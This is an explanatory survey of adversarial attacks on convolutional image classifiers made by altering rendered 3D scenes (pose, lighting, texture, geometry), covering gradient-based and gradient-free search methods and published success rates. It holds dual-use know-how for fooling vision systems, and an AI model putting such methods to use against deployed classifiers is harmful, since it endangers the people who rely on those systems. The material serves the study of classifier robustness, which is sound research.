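# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers through rendered 3D scenes, and their transfer between convolutional networks

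## What does it mean to attack a classifier through a 3D scene?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and names what it shows. Between 2012 and 2017, the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet and DenseNet, which apply the same small learned filters across the whole picture. CNNs are accurate on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can mislead them with a change to the picture too slight to notice. An attacker can also change the scene rather than edit the picture directly, by turning, denting or repainting the object, or by moving a lamp. A rendered 3D scene is stored in a computer as a list of numbers, from which a graphics program draws the picture. An attack through such a scene uses a search procedure to look for a change to those numbers that makes the classifier err.

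### Classifiers and pixel attacks

A classifier receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, usually from 0 to 255. It turns the list into a probability for each label it has, and its answer is the label with the highest probability. Many of the experiments use the labels of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, one of which is "school bus". *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the top label from Inception-v3, the main network in the study, is correct for 77.45% of ImageNet pictures.

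The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture x that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f assign that label, so that f(x + r) = l. They found such a change for every picture they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. In one set, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich", at an average distortion of about 0.0065 with pixel values from 0 to 1. Researchers are still studying this puzzle. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from a picture of a panda whose altered version looks identical to the human eye but gets a different label.

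Later work usually fixes the size of the change in advance and asks for the worst error within it. In a *pixel attack* of this sort, no pixel value may move by more than a set amount ε:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The pictures that satisfy this rule form a *pixel norm-ball* around the original. A norm measures the length of a list of numbers; this one takes the largest entry, while others combine all the entries. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used an ε of .007 against the GoogLeNet network, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit picture can record. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tried values from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale and then kept to 16 or less, where people take the change for slight noise if they notice it.

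Goodfellow and colleagues give a simple, at least partial, explanation of why such small changes are enough, using the linear case. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. A color image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

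Adversarial perturbations are conventionally small, but the definition of an adversarial example does not require this. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. A bus lying on its roof can be an adversarial example only under this wider definition.

### The move from pixels to objects

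A pixel attack assumes that the attacker can change the pixel values that pass from the camera to the classifier. Such direct access to the input is realistic for a spam filter or a malware detector. But Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that a robot, a surveillance system or a phone takes its input from a sensor, and that an attacker standing in front of the sensor cannot control individual pixels. They printed their altered pictures, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that Inception-v3 still mislabelled a large fraction of the photographs.

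Earlier experiments with printed adversarial images had pointed the camera more or less straight at the page. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites two studies, from 2016 and 2017, in which such images often stopped fooling the classifier after minor transformations. A solid object is harder still, because it turns and foreshortens in ways that a flat print does not. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues therefore included a 3D model and its renderer in the attack, altered the colours on the surface of a turtle, and 3D-printed the result. Inception-v3 labelled the printed turtle a rifle from most viewpoints.

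In the same year, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, went beyond surface colour to alter lighting, reflection, rotation and position. A pixel attack can change neighbouring pixels independently, so the resulting pattern is very unlikely to match a simple physical change such as rotating an object. Changes to the scene can in principle happen in the real world, so they suspected that these are the more serious security concern. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, similarly argued that pixels measure light that has already interacted with the shapes in a physical scene, so a constraint on pixels alone ignores how images form.

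The security argument does not depend on 3D graphics. Gilmer and colleagues ask what real attackers need, giving the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright check. Viewers don't mind a cropped picture or a wide border, so the change can be as visible as the attacker likes, provided it preserves the content. Most scene attacks fit this description better than they fit a norm-ball constraint. By 2025 the contrast had become standard. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), for example, describes physical attacks as often conspicuous because they must work across lighting, pose and distance.

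The attacker can usually touch the object but not the camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an exception, in which a printed pattern of dots fixed to the camera made a ResNet-50 network give the attackers' chosen label for most frames of a video. Some studies don't assume an attacker. Alcorn and colleagues use attack methods to look for errors that could occur naturally, and mention a car on autopilot that hit a white truck after failing to recognise it against a bright sky.

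### From scene to prediction

A *renderer* is a program that computes a 2D image from a description of a 3D scene. A physically based renderer does this by modelling light: rays leave the sources, objects reflect, transmit or absorb them, and some of them arrive at the camera. The description consists of *scene parameters*, the numbers that fix where everything is and what it looks like. Write s for these numbers, r for the renderer and f, as before, for the classifier. The whole chain is then

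prediction = f(r(s))

Zeng and colleagues use the same formulation with different notation. The attacker does not retrain the network, so the weights in f stay fixed.

A pixel attack adds a small change δ to the rendered image, producing f(r(s) + δ). A *scene attack* instead adds a change Δ to the scene parameters before rendering, producing f(r(s + Δ)). A pixel attack can change each pixel value separately, whereas changing one scene parameter may alter thousands of pixels together. A scene attack can also reach only images the renderer can draw, which is the main reason Zeng and colleagues give for finding scene attacks harder. The number of scene parameters varies widely. Alcorn and colleagues searched over six, three for position and three for rotation; Zeng and colleagues had fourteen in one experiment; and the renderer that Liu and colleagues built can handle more than 100,000. How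 an attacker finds a good Δ depends on whether the renderer is *differentiable*, meaning that it also computes how each pixel would respond to a slight change in each parameter.

Scene changes have no natural counterpart to ε. Rotation is measured in degrees, position in units of length and light in units of brightness, so no single threshold covers all three. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure the size of a scene change by how much it alters the rendered pixels.

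### What an attacker can change

A school bus, which Alcorn and colleagues use to illustrate their own method, can serve for all the parts of a scene.

| Part of the scene | What the numbers record | One change to the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Positions of the vertices, the corner points of the triangles that make up the surface | The roof sags by a few centimetres |
| Texture | The colour pattern wrapped around the surface | A faint mottling covers the yellow paint |
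| Material | How the surface reflects light | Matt paint becomes glossy |
| Pose | Position and rotation of the object | The bus lies on its side |
| Lighting | Direction, brightness and colour of the light sources | A low sun shines from behind the bus |
| Camera | Position, direction and angle of view | The camera moves up close to the bumper |

Some of the categories in the table overlap. Turning the bus and moving the camera around it give the same outline of the bus, though the light falls on it differently, so papers on "viewpoint" and papers on "pose" often study nearly the same thing. The geometry category includes two different kinds of change. Liu and colleagues move the vertices, which also changes the direction each small patch of surface faces (its *normal*). Zeng and colleagues alter the normals directly, point by point. This changes the shading as if the surface had relief,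 but there may be no real surface with those normals, so the object may be impossible to build.

The background can also be a parameter. Alcorn and colleagues list it with the others but keep it one plain colour, because a classifier may get the label right from the background alone.

The object must still be a school bus after the attacker's changes, or the classifier has made no mistake by labeling it something else. In a pixel attack, the tiny ε ensures that it is, but in a scene attack somebody has to check. A large enough change of geometry makes a different object, and a camera pressed against the bumper produces a yellow rectangle that a person could not identify either.

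Research is spread very unevenly across these parts. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the use of differentiable rendering for attacks, covers 28 works and classes 24 of them as attack papers. Texture, which includes material in this scheme, leads with 15, followed by geometry with 7, pose with 5, illumination with 2 and sensors with 1. The counts add up to 30 because some papers alter more than one thing. The survey's explanation for texture's lead is that the earliest adversarial work dealt with 2D images. A texture is itself an image, so the older methods carry over with little change, and Liu and colleagues even class the turtle as a variant of the pixel norm-ball. Lighting has attracted little work, according to the survey, because there is a lack of tools that control it realistically across a whole scene. The single sensor paper searches for camera rotations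 that make a face-recognition system mistake a reconstructed face for someone else's.

These counts give only a rough picture of the field. Of the 24 attack papers, 18 aim at wrong labels, but 17 aim at missed detections by object detectors, which must also locate objects in the image, so the list only partly overlaps with work on classifiers. It omits the work of Athalye and colleagues and includes two general papers from 2016 that predate this line of research. The overall pattern is still believable, and *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) also finds that 3D attacks are much less studied than 2D ones.

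### What the attacker wants and knows

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), organizes its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a 3D scene, the attacker's capabilities include which parts of the scene they can change. The goal can be untargeted or targeted. An *untargeted attack* succeeds when the classifier gives the bus any wrong label, so the attacker lowers the probability of "school bus" in f(r(s)). A *targeted attack* succeeds only when the classifier gives the bus a particular wrong label chosen beforehand, such as "ostrich", so the attacker raises the probability of that label. Success rates for the two are not comparable. ImageNet has many similar categories, and Kurakin and colleagues note that an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. Labelling a school bus "minibus" would also count as a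 success for an untargeted attack.

An attacker's knowledge of the network can range from *white-box* to *black-box* access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's internals and can compute how the output responds to the input. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, perhaps only a limited number of times. Researchers also use "black-box" for an attack computed on one network and then tried on another without any queries, which is a different procedure with a different chance of success. Knowing the network is separate from controlling its input. For example, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) considers an adversary who knows every weight in the model but can change only the object in the world.

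### Three meanings of transfer

Suppose an attacker has made a misleading scene s* using a *source network* f₁, a renderer r₁ and a viewpoint v₁. The attack "transfers" if it still works after something has changed, and researchers use the word for at least three different changes.

- **Another network.** The image r₁(s*, v₁) stays the same and goes to an *unseen network* f₂, which played no part in computing the attack. This is *cross-network transfer*.
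- **Another viewpoint.** The network and the renderer stay the same and the camera moves, which gives f₁(r₁(s*, v₂)).
- **Another renderer.** A different program draws the same scene from the same place, which gives f₁(r₂(s*, v₁)). This is *cross-renderer transfer*. A photograph of a manufactured copy is the extreme case, with the physical world in the role of r₂.

Success at one kind of transfer is weak evidence of success at the others. A texture may mislead Inception-v3 from every side and have no effect on ResNet, or mislead both from only one angle. Papers also use the term differently. Goodfellow and colleagues call examples "transferable" between two models, Athalye and colleagues speak of transfer to the physical world, and Hull and colleagues use "transferability" also for one flat pattern that works on several different 3D objects. A single demonstration can involve more than one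 kind of transfer. Kurakin and colleagues altered a picture of a washing machine without access to a phone app's network, then printed it and pointed the app at the print, so both the network and the path from picture to pixels were new.

Measuring transfer between networks also requires the *base error rate*, which is how often the unseen network misclassifies comparable scenes that were not optimised against any network. If it already mislabels 60 in 100 buses in odd positions, an attack that appears to transfer 65 times in 100 has achieved almost nothing. Szegedy and colleagues included a similar check in their first transfer experiments, which used small networks that classify handwritten digits. Digits altered to fool one network produced an error rate of 20.3% on another, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors.

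## How is a misleading change to a scene found?

An attacker usually starts from a scene that the classifier labels correctly and changes it a little at a time until the label is wrong. Each round of the search has five steps.

1. The renderer draws the current scene.
2. The classifier turns the picture into a probability for every label.
3. A program computes the *loss*, a single number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal.
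4. The program works out how fast the loss would rise or fall if each scene parameter changed slightly. The list of these rates is the *gradient*.
5. The program moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next round starts from the new scene.

The search ends when the attack succeeds or after a set number of rounds. Engineers train neural networks with the same method, *gradient descent*, but adjust the network's weights instead of the scene. Most of the difficulty is in step 4, because ordinary graphics programs draw pictures without computing any gradient.

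For an untargeted attack the loss can simply be the probability of the correct label, which is what Zeng and colleagues use. Liu and colleagues use a cost that covers targeted attacks as well. Write p_d for the probability of the label that the attacker wants to decrease and p_i for the probability of the label to increase. Their cost is a difference of two cross-entropies, and for single labels it comes to

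C = log p_d − log p_i

If the classifier gives "school bus" a probability of 0.9 and "ostrich" 0.001, C is about 6.8. C falls below zero when "ostrich" becomes more probable than "school bus". An untargeted attack omits the second term.

The attacker can also add up the losses for several cameras. Liu and colleagues gave two cameras different target labels and obtained a single jaguar shape that the classifier labelled a cat from one side and a dog from the other. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the loss over many sampled viewpoints and lights.

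### From the label back to the scene

With a differentiable renderer, the program gets the gradient from the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the rates of change along a sequence of steps. Liu and colleagues write I for the image and U for the numbers that describe the lighting. Then

∂C/∂U = (∂C/∂I) (∂I/∂U)

The first factor is the rate at which the cost changes with each pixel. Every gradient-based pixel attack computes it too, by working backwards through the network. The second factor is the rate at which each pixel changes with each lighting number, and it comes from the renderer. The update in step 5 is then

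U ← U − γ (∂C/∂I) (∂I/∂U)

where γ sets the size of the step.

Geometry needs one more link, because in this renderer a moved vertex changes the brightness of the triangles around it through their normals. With V for the vertex positions and N for the normals,

∂C/∂V = (∂C/∂I) (∂I/∂N) (∂N/∂V)

The last factor has a short exact form. Take one triangle with unit normal n and one of its corners v. The 3×3 table of rates at which the three components of n change with the three coordinates of v (the *Jacobian*) is

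∂n/∂v = h nᵀ / ‖h‖²

Here h is the height vector, the shortest line from the corner to the opposite edge. (Liu and colleagues describe h as running from the edge to the corner, but that gives the wrong sign, because raising a corner tilts the normal towards the opposite edge.) The factor nᵀ keeps only the part of the movement perpendicular to the triangle, since sliding a corner within the triangle's plane doesn't turn the surface. Dividing by the squared length of h makes the normals of small triangles more sensitive to movement. Raising a corner of a triangle on the bus roof by 1 cm turns the normal by about 3 degrees if the triangle is 20 cm high, and by about 11 degrees if it is 5 cm high.

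Liu and colleagues subdivide their shapes to more than 10,000 vertices before attacking them, so that the search has more positions to adjust. By the formula above, the smaller triangles should also make the shading respond more strongly to each movement. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) report a result in *MeshAdv* that fits this account. Their attack moved vertices farthest in sharply curved regions close to the camera, where, they argue, a small displacement greatly changes the normals and hence the shading.

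### Lighting as a sum of smooth patterns

Light can reach an object from every direction, so describing it fully requires a brightness for every point on a sphere around the scene. Liu and colleagues build this description from *spherical harmonics*, a set of standard patterns on the sphere that work as sine waves do for sound. The patterns come in bands. Band 0 is uniform light, band 1 is light stronger on one side, and each higher band has finer detail. Band l contains 2l + 1 patterns, so bands 0 to 6 contain 49 in total. Each pattern has a coefficient for red, green and blue, which gives the 49×3 = 147 numbers that the attack adjusts.

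The bands stop at 6, so no choice of coefficients can make the light vary sharply between nearby directions. Liu and colleagues argue that this keeps the lighting realistic, because everyday light varies mostly slowly with direction. They cite a 2001 result by Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan that the lowest bands alone reproduce the look of a matte object to within about 1% of pixel intensity.

The matte surface does some of the filtering itself. In this model the colour of a point is

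R = ρ Σ U_lm a_l Y_lm(n)

where ρ is the surface colour, Y_lm(n) is the value of a pattern in the direction of the normal, m numbers the patterns within a band, and a_l is a fixed weight for each band. The formulas that Liu and colleagues give for these weights make a_6 one sixty-fourth of a_0, and make a_3 and a_5 exactly zero. So 18 of the 49 coefficients for each colour have no effect on the picture. The formula is also linear in U, so the derivative with respect to each coefficient is just ρ a_l Y_lm(n), which is cheap to compute.

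Spherical harmonics exclude finely patterned light but still allow light that is far too dim or strangely coloured. When Liu and colleagues used adversarial lighting to train a network, they stopped each search after 30 rounds to avoid extremes such as turning the lights off. Xiao and colleagues also object that these lighting changes are visible. Liu and colleagues tried a stricter option, allowing only daylight. They used a standard sky model with three parameters, one for haze and two for the sun's position, which added one more step to the chain rule. Misleading skies exist, but they were harder to find with only three parameters to adjust.

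### Why edges break the gradient

*GenDR* (2022) describes the two stages in which a standard renderer draws a picture. The renderer first works out where each triangle falls in the image, and this stage is already differentiable. It then performs *rasterisation*, in which it finds the triangles that cover each pixel and shows the nearest one. Only that nearest triangle influences the pixel (*Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D*, 2020).

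A pixel just outside the outline of a plain yellow bus shows the grey wall behind the bus. As the bus moves towards the pixel, the pixel stays grey until the outline crosses its centre, and then turns yellow at once. A graph of the pixel's colour against the bus's position is therefore a step, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. GenDR makes this point formally. Conventional renderers are already differentiable almost everywhere, but this does not mean that their gradients are useful.

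How much this matters depends on what the attacker changes. Changing the lighting does not move outlines, and the colour inside a triangle varies smoothly with the light. Shadows have edges of their own, but the renderer Liu and colleagues built does not draw shadows. Small dents affect the picture mainly through shading. A change of pose is the hard case, because when a bus turns, much of the change in the picture comes from surfaces appearing or disappearing.

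### Renderers that supply a gradient

One remedy is to keep the ordinary picture and approximate its gradient. The renderer in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (2017) draws sharp edges as usual, but when it computes gradients it replaces the sudden jump in a pixel's colour with a gradual, linear change. The slope is then no longer zero, and the renderer gives gradients for both vertices and textures. These gradients are inexact, because they belong to a slightly different picture from the one the classifier receives. *Soft Rasterizer* (2019) points out that this renderer also passes no gradient to triangles hidden behind others and cannot adjust the depth of individual triangles. Its own renderer softens the picture itself, so that all triangles contribute to a pixel with varying weights and even hidden ones receive a gradient.

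Liu and colleagues instead leave visibility out of the gradient. They argue that a small enough movement of a vertex changes only the shading of a pixel, not which triangle it shows. They can differentiate the shading exactly because they assume matte surfaces, distant lights, one colour per triangle, and light that travels straight from the source to the object and on to the camera. With these simplifications, an attack normally needs fewer than 10 rounds and takes a few seconds. The renderer also handles detailed scenes, whereas OpenDR, an earlier differentiable renderer, ran out of memory above 3,500 variables.

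Ignoring visibility can send the search in a poor direction, but it can't make a failed attack look successful, because the program draws each new scene in full before classifying it. The main drawback is that it limits the changes the attack can make. Alcorn and colleagues object that the attack's tiny changes of shape have much the same effect as repainting the surface. Liu and colleagues list changes of pose as future work that would need the missing visibility derivatives.

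A neural network can also learn to imitate a renderer, and such a network is already differentiable. Zeng and colleagues used one that takes as input a map of surface normals, a map of the incoming light and a description of the material. They then applied the sign rule used in pixel attacks, which moves every parameter up or down by the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient entry. The camera and the object's outline stay fixed, which avoids the problem with edges but also prevents the attack from turning or shifting the object. Liu and colleagues add that a learned renderer reproduces the style of its training images, which makes its gradients inaccurate. They also report that attacks using it take 12 minutes on average.

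### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

The renderers above need a 3D model made of triangles. Two newer methods build a scene from photographs and are differentiable by design. A *neural radiance field* (NeRF) is a neural network that stores one scene and gives a colour and a density for any point in it. To draw a pixel, the program blends the colours along a line of sight, so surfaces fade into one another at their outlines.

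The survey *RenderBender* describes two classifier attacks of this kind. ViewFool (2022) fitted a NeRF to 100 images of each object and looked for viewpoints that mislead a classifier. TT3D (2024) altered the shape stored in the NeRF and then extracted an ordinary triangle mesh from it. According to the survey, TT3D is hard to scale up because it requires heavy optimisation.

*Gaussian splatting* replaces the network with a large collection of soft-edged coloured blobs. *DefenseSplat* (2026) lists the parameters of each blob as position, scale, orientation and colour. An attacker could adjust all of these by gradient descent. The colour may also depend on the direction of view, again through spherical harmonics. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) exploits this by fine-tuning publicly available splatting scenes so that an object looks different from different directions. The attacker does not need the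 original training photographs or to know the architecture of the model under attack.

There is still little evidence, however, about splatting attacks on image classifiers. ComplicitSplat describes an earlier attack on a single classifier, CLIP ViT-B/16, which is a transformer, not a CNN. That attack altered the photographs used for the reconstruction, not the finished scene, so it is closer to a pixel attack than to a scene attack. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* describes another early attack, which alters the training images so that the reconstruction needs far more blobs, time and memory. It does not target a classifier. In February 2026 DefenseSplat still called adversarial attacks on splatting "largely underexplored".

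### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can avoid differentiable renderers by treating the renderer and the classifier as a single function that takes scene parameters and returns probabilities. The attacker can then use any renderer, including ones that produce much better images, and needs only black-box access to the network.

*Random search* is the simplest version. Alcorn and colleagues drew a new random pose in every round and kept the best. They found that distance from the camera strongly affected the prediction, so they also made a variant that tried ten random poses at each of 30 evenly spaced distances, then searched randomly around the two most promising distances.

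*Finite differences* estimate the gradient by trial. To find out how the loss L responds to one parameter w, the program renders the scene twice, with w slightly higher and slightly lower, and computes

∂L/∂w ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h

Alcorn and colleagues set h to 0.001 for every parameter. They describe each rotation angle by its cosine and sine, because 0 and 360 degrees are the same rotation but are far apart as numbers. This gives nine parameters, three for position and two for each of the three angles.

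These trial renders do capture changes of visibility, but noisily. In the experiments by Alcorn and colleagues, a sideways shift of 0.09 units corresponded to about 2 pixels, so a shift of 0.001 is roughly a fiftieth of a pixel. A shift that small changes few pixels along the outline, but it changes those completely.

Methods that use only the values of the loss are called *zeroth-order optimisation*. Zeng and colleagues used one such method with Blender, a high-quality renderer that gives no gradients, to search over lights, position, rotation and colour. Each step can estimate the gradient for only a random subset of the parameters, which reduces the number of renders. They allowed at most 500 steps against AlexNet and 200 against a 34-layer ResNet.

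Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways of finding a pose that produces a chosen wrong label. They used 30 objects and, for each, the 50 wrong labels that random search had produced most often. Every method made 50 attempts per label. Each attempt started from a pose that the systematic random search had found and was allowed 100 steps.

| Method | Median hit rate | Median highest probability of the target label |
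|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Neural Mesh Renderer gradients | 32% | 0.22 |

Finite differences did better than random search partly because it used more renders. Both methods ran for the same number of steps, but a step takes 18 renders with finite differences and only one with random search. Random search would probably have done better with 18 times as many poses. The figures for both methods are also higher because random search had already shown that each of the chosen labels could be reached. A label picked arbitrarily from the 1,000 in ImageNet would be harder to reach.

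The authors say the 32% is not directly comparable with the other two results because the differentiable renderer needed different lighting settings, which they matched by eye, and finer meshes, which they prepared by hand. They still believe finite differences gave the steadier gradients. Early trials with the differentiable renderer alone gave them the same impression, as its gradients were so noisy that they had to split each movement into 50 rotations and a translation to get better results.

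Hidden surfaces might explain some of the noise, since this renderer gives them no gradient. Alcorn and colleagues tried six cameras at once, partly so that surfaces hidden from one camera would be visible to another. The success rate fell for both objects they tested, from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a tiger cat. But at each step they used only the camera with the lowest loss, so this did not fully test the explanation.

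The result shouldn't count against differentiable rendering in general. Xiao and colleagues used the same renderer to move vertices and change surface colours, and their targeted attacks almost always succeeded. They also allowed 1,000 iterations in each of five rounds, compared with 100 steps here. Still, one would expect this contrast if approximate gradients handle shading well and moving outlines badly.

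### What a step costs

Central differences require two renders per parameter, and each render needs its own pass through the classifier. With nine pose parameters, that is 18 renders per step, or 1,800 for a search of 100 steps.

| What the attacker changes | Parameters | Renders per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pose, with cosines and sines | 9 | 18 |
| Lights, position, rotation and colour | 14 | 28 |
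| Spherical-harmonic lighting | 147 | 294 |
| Positions of 10,000 vertices | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| A colour texture of 512×512 pixels | 786,432 | 1,572,864 |

At 1,000 renders a second, one step on the texture would take about 26 minutes, and 100 steps would take almost two days. A differentiable renderer gets all 786,432 rates from one forward pass and one backward pass. Estimating only a random subset of the rates makes each step faster, but each step then leaves most of the texture unchanged, so the search needs more steps.

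When an attack changes only a handful of parameters, searching without gradients can be faster. Alcorn and colleagues found their ordinary renderer several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one, so 18 ordinary renders could take less time than a single differentiable render. This is why searches without gradients mostly change pose and simple lighting, and why attacks on textures and detailed shapes nearly always use gradients.

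### Keeping the change plausible

If the loss contains nothing except the label, the search is free to cover a bus in spikes. Xiao and colleagues therefore minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_adv + λ L_perceptual

L_adv is the usual loss for the target label, and λ sets the importance of the penalty L_perceptual. For changes of shape the penalty is a *Laplacian loss*, which compares the displacement of each vertex, Δvᵢ, with the displacements of the vertices connected to it:

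L_perceptual = Σᵢ Σ_q ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖²

where q runs over the neighbours of vertex i. Suppose that one vertex with six neighbours rises by 1 cm and nothing else moves. Each of the six pairs appears twice in the sum, so the penalty is 12. If every vertex rises by 1 cm, no pair differs and the penalty is zero. In a broad, shallow dent, where neighbours differ by only 0.1 cm, each pair adds 0.02. The penalty thus discourages jagged changes and puts no direct limit on large smooth ones.

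λ must be low enough for the label to change but high enough to keep the surface smooth. Xiao and colleagues find a value by binary search, in five rounds of 1,000 iterations each, so one shape can take up to 5,000 iterations. Liu and colleagues, who have no such penalty to balance, use fewer than 10. For changes of surface colour, Xiao and colleagues instead penalise differences between neighbouring pixels of the rendered image.

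Zeng and colleagues limit how much the picture changes. With Blender, they add the squared change in the pixels to the loss. With the learned renderer, they set a hard limit and cut back any pixel that has changed by more than 18 on the 0–255 scale. After pixels are cut back, the picture no longer corresponds exactly to any set of scene parameters. This hardly mattered in practice, because in the attacks on ResNet an average of at most 6.3 pixels out of about 200,000 had to be cut back.

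Attacks that involve manufacturing the altered object need further penalties. RenderBender describes a *non-printability score*, the product of the distances between a colour and each colour a printer can produce, which is zero if the colour is printable. For shapes, some attacks use the *Chamfer distance*, which grows as the points of the altered surface move away from those of the original.

Alcorn and colleagues need no smoothness penalty because they only rotate and move a rigid object, leaving its shape and texture unchanged. Their only restriction is that the object's centre must stay within the camera's view.

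## Is a classifier harder to fool through the scene than through the pixels?

Zeng and colleagues attacked the same pictures through the pixels and through the scene, and attacking through the scene was harder with both renderers they tried. Fewer scene attacks succeeded, and the successful ones changed the picture more. A year later, Xiao and colleagues could make a classifier give a wrong label of their choice almost every time by slightly denting or repainting an object. The results are compatible because the groups let the attacker change different things and set different limits on the changes.

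### The same pictures attacked both ways

The first comparison used objects in 55 categories from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet and ResNet-34, both pretrained on ImageNet photographs, on renderings of these objects. AlexNet classified 73.59% of new renderings correctly and ResNet-34 classified 79.35% correctly. For the attacks, they chose the five images in each category that ResNet-34 classified correctly with the most confidence, then dropped those that AlexNet got wrong, which left 233.

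The attacks were untargeted and white-box, with at most 120 rounds each. A learned renderer supplied gradients for three groups of scene parameters: surface normals, illumination and material. To compare the size of the changes, the authors compute a *perceptibility* p from the rendered picture:

p = √[ (1/N) Σ ‖Δyᵢ‖² ]

Here N is the number of pixels and Δyᵢ is the change in the red, green and blue values of pixel i, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives p in thousandths.

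| What the attacker changes | AlexNet: success | AlexNet: p | ResNet-34: success | ResNet-34: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% | 5.7 | 99.57% | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 10.8 | 88.41% | 9.3 |
| Illumination | 29.61% | 25.8 | 14.16% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.88% | 25.8 | 3.43% | 55.2 |
| Normals, illumination and material together | 94.42% | 18.1 | 94.85% | 16.4 |

The combined attack succeeds nearly as often as the pixel attack but changes the picture about three times as much. These changes are still faint: if every pixel and colour changed equally, a p of 5.7 would be less than one step on the 0–255 scale, and 18.1 would be between two and three steps. The largest value, 55.2, would be about eight steps, but it seems to come from only eight pictures, the 3.43% in which a change of material fooled ResNet-34.

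Surface normals account for most of the combined attack's success, and they are also the scene parameters most like pixels. The normal map holds two angles for each pixel, so a 448×448 image gives the attacker 401,408 numbers to adjust, each with a very local effect. Zeng and colleagues think this is why changing normals works so much better than changing light or material, where one number alters many pixels at once.

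The cap on pixel changes does not explain why lighting and material attacks so often failed. In the attacks on ResNet-34, lighting changes pushed an average of only 1.6 pixels per picture over the cap of 18 steps, and material changes pushed none over it. Most of these searches therefore failed without using all the change the cap allowed. The adjustments in each round were also kept small to avoid exceeding the cap, so some searches may have run out of rounds.

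The learned renderer cannot move an object, so Zeng and colleagues used Blender to change the pose. The attacker could now adjust 14 parameters: five for the lighting (the strength of the surrounding light, and the strength and position of one lamp) and three each for the object's colour, position and rotation. The test set contained 102 pictures, the two most confidently classified from each of 51 categories. Pixel attacks fooled AlexNet on 99 of them and ResNet-34 on all 102. Scene attacks fooled AlexNet on 14 and ResNet-34 on 6.

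Part of this much wider gap probably comes from the search settings, which suit pixels far better than lamps and rotations. They used the Adam optimiser, which moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most in each step. With their learning rate of 0.002, the 500 steps allowed against AlexNet could move a scene parameter by about 1 unit, and the 200 steps allowed against ResNet-34 by about 0.4. If the pixel attacks needed changes of a few thousandths, as they did with the other renderer, two or three steps in the right direction would be enough. They accept in their supplement that a more powerful optimiser could find more misleading scenes.

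Researchers are still working on better searches with realistic renderers, because differentiable renderers give up many physical characteristics of rendering (*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, 2025). *UNDREAM* (Phute et al., 2025) connects a photorealistic simulator to a differentiable renderer, so an attacker can use gradients to alter an object in a scene with realistic weather and lighting. The 14 and 6 successes out of 102 came from one early search method, and a better one would probably find more.

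Zeng and colleagues found the same ranking on a second task, in which a network answers questions about a rendered scene. Attacks on pixels succeeded 96.33% of the time, on surface normals 83.67%, on lighting 48.67%, on material 8.33%, and on all three scene properties together 90.67%. With Blender as the renderer, 66 out of 100 pixel attacks succeeded within 500 steps, but only 22 scene attacks did.

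One advantage of a scene attack with few parameters is that researchers can test its parts separately and together. Zeng and colleagues divided the 14 parameters into four groups and applied the changes in all 16 combinations. In one picture, the effects of colour and rotation were roughly additive. In another, rotation did little alone, but together with the colour change it caused a drop of 26%.

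### From a misleading picture back to a scene

Pixel attacks would be a more practical threat if some real scene looked exactly like the altered picture. To look for such scenes, Zeng and colleagues computed a pixel attack, then searched for normals, lighting and material that would reproduce the attacked picture when rendered. The search minimised the sum of absolute differences between the rendered and attacked pictures, and they tried three learning rates with each of two optimisers. AlexNet still gave the wrong label in only 8 cases, and it returned to the true label in the vast majority of the others.

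All 233 pixel attacks on AlexNet had succeeded, so 8 is 3.4% of them. But the test is weaker evidence than this percentage suggests. The difference between the pictures stayed mostly constant during the search, so the search barely got closer to the attacked picture. If it also stayed close to its starting point, it ended with nearly the original rendering, which AlexNet had classified correctly. The true label would then come back whether or not a matching scene existed somewhere else. The paper makes a similar reservation, concluding that matching scenes either do not exist or cannot be found with the available search methods. It suggests re-rendering as a possible defence.

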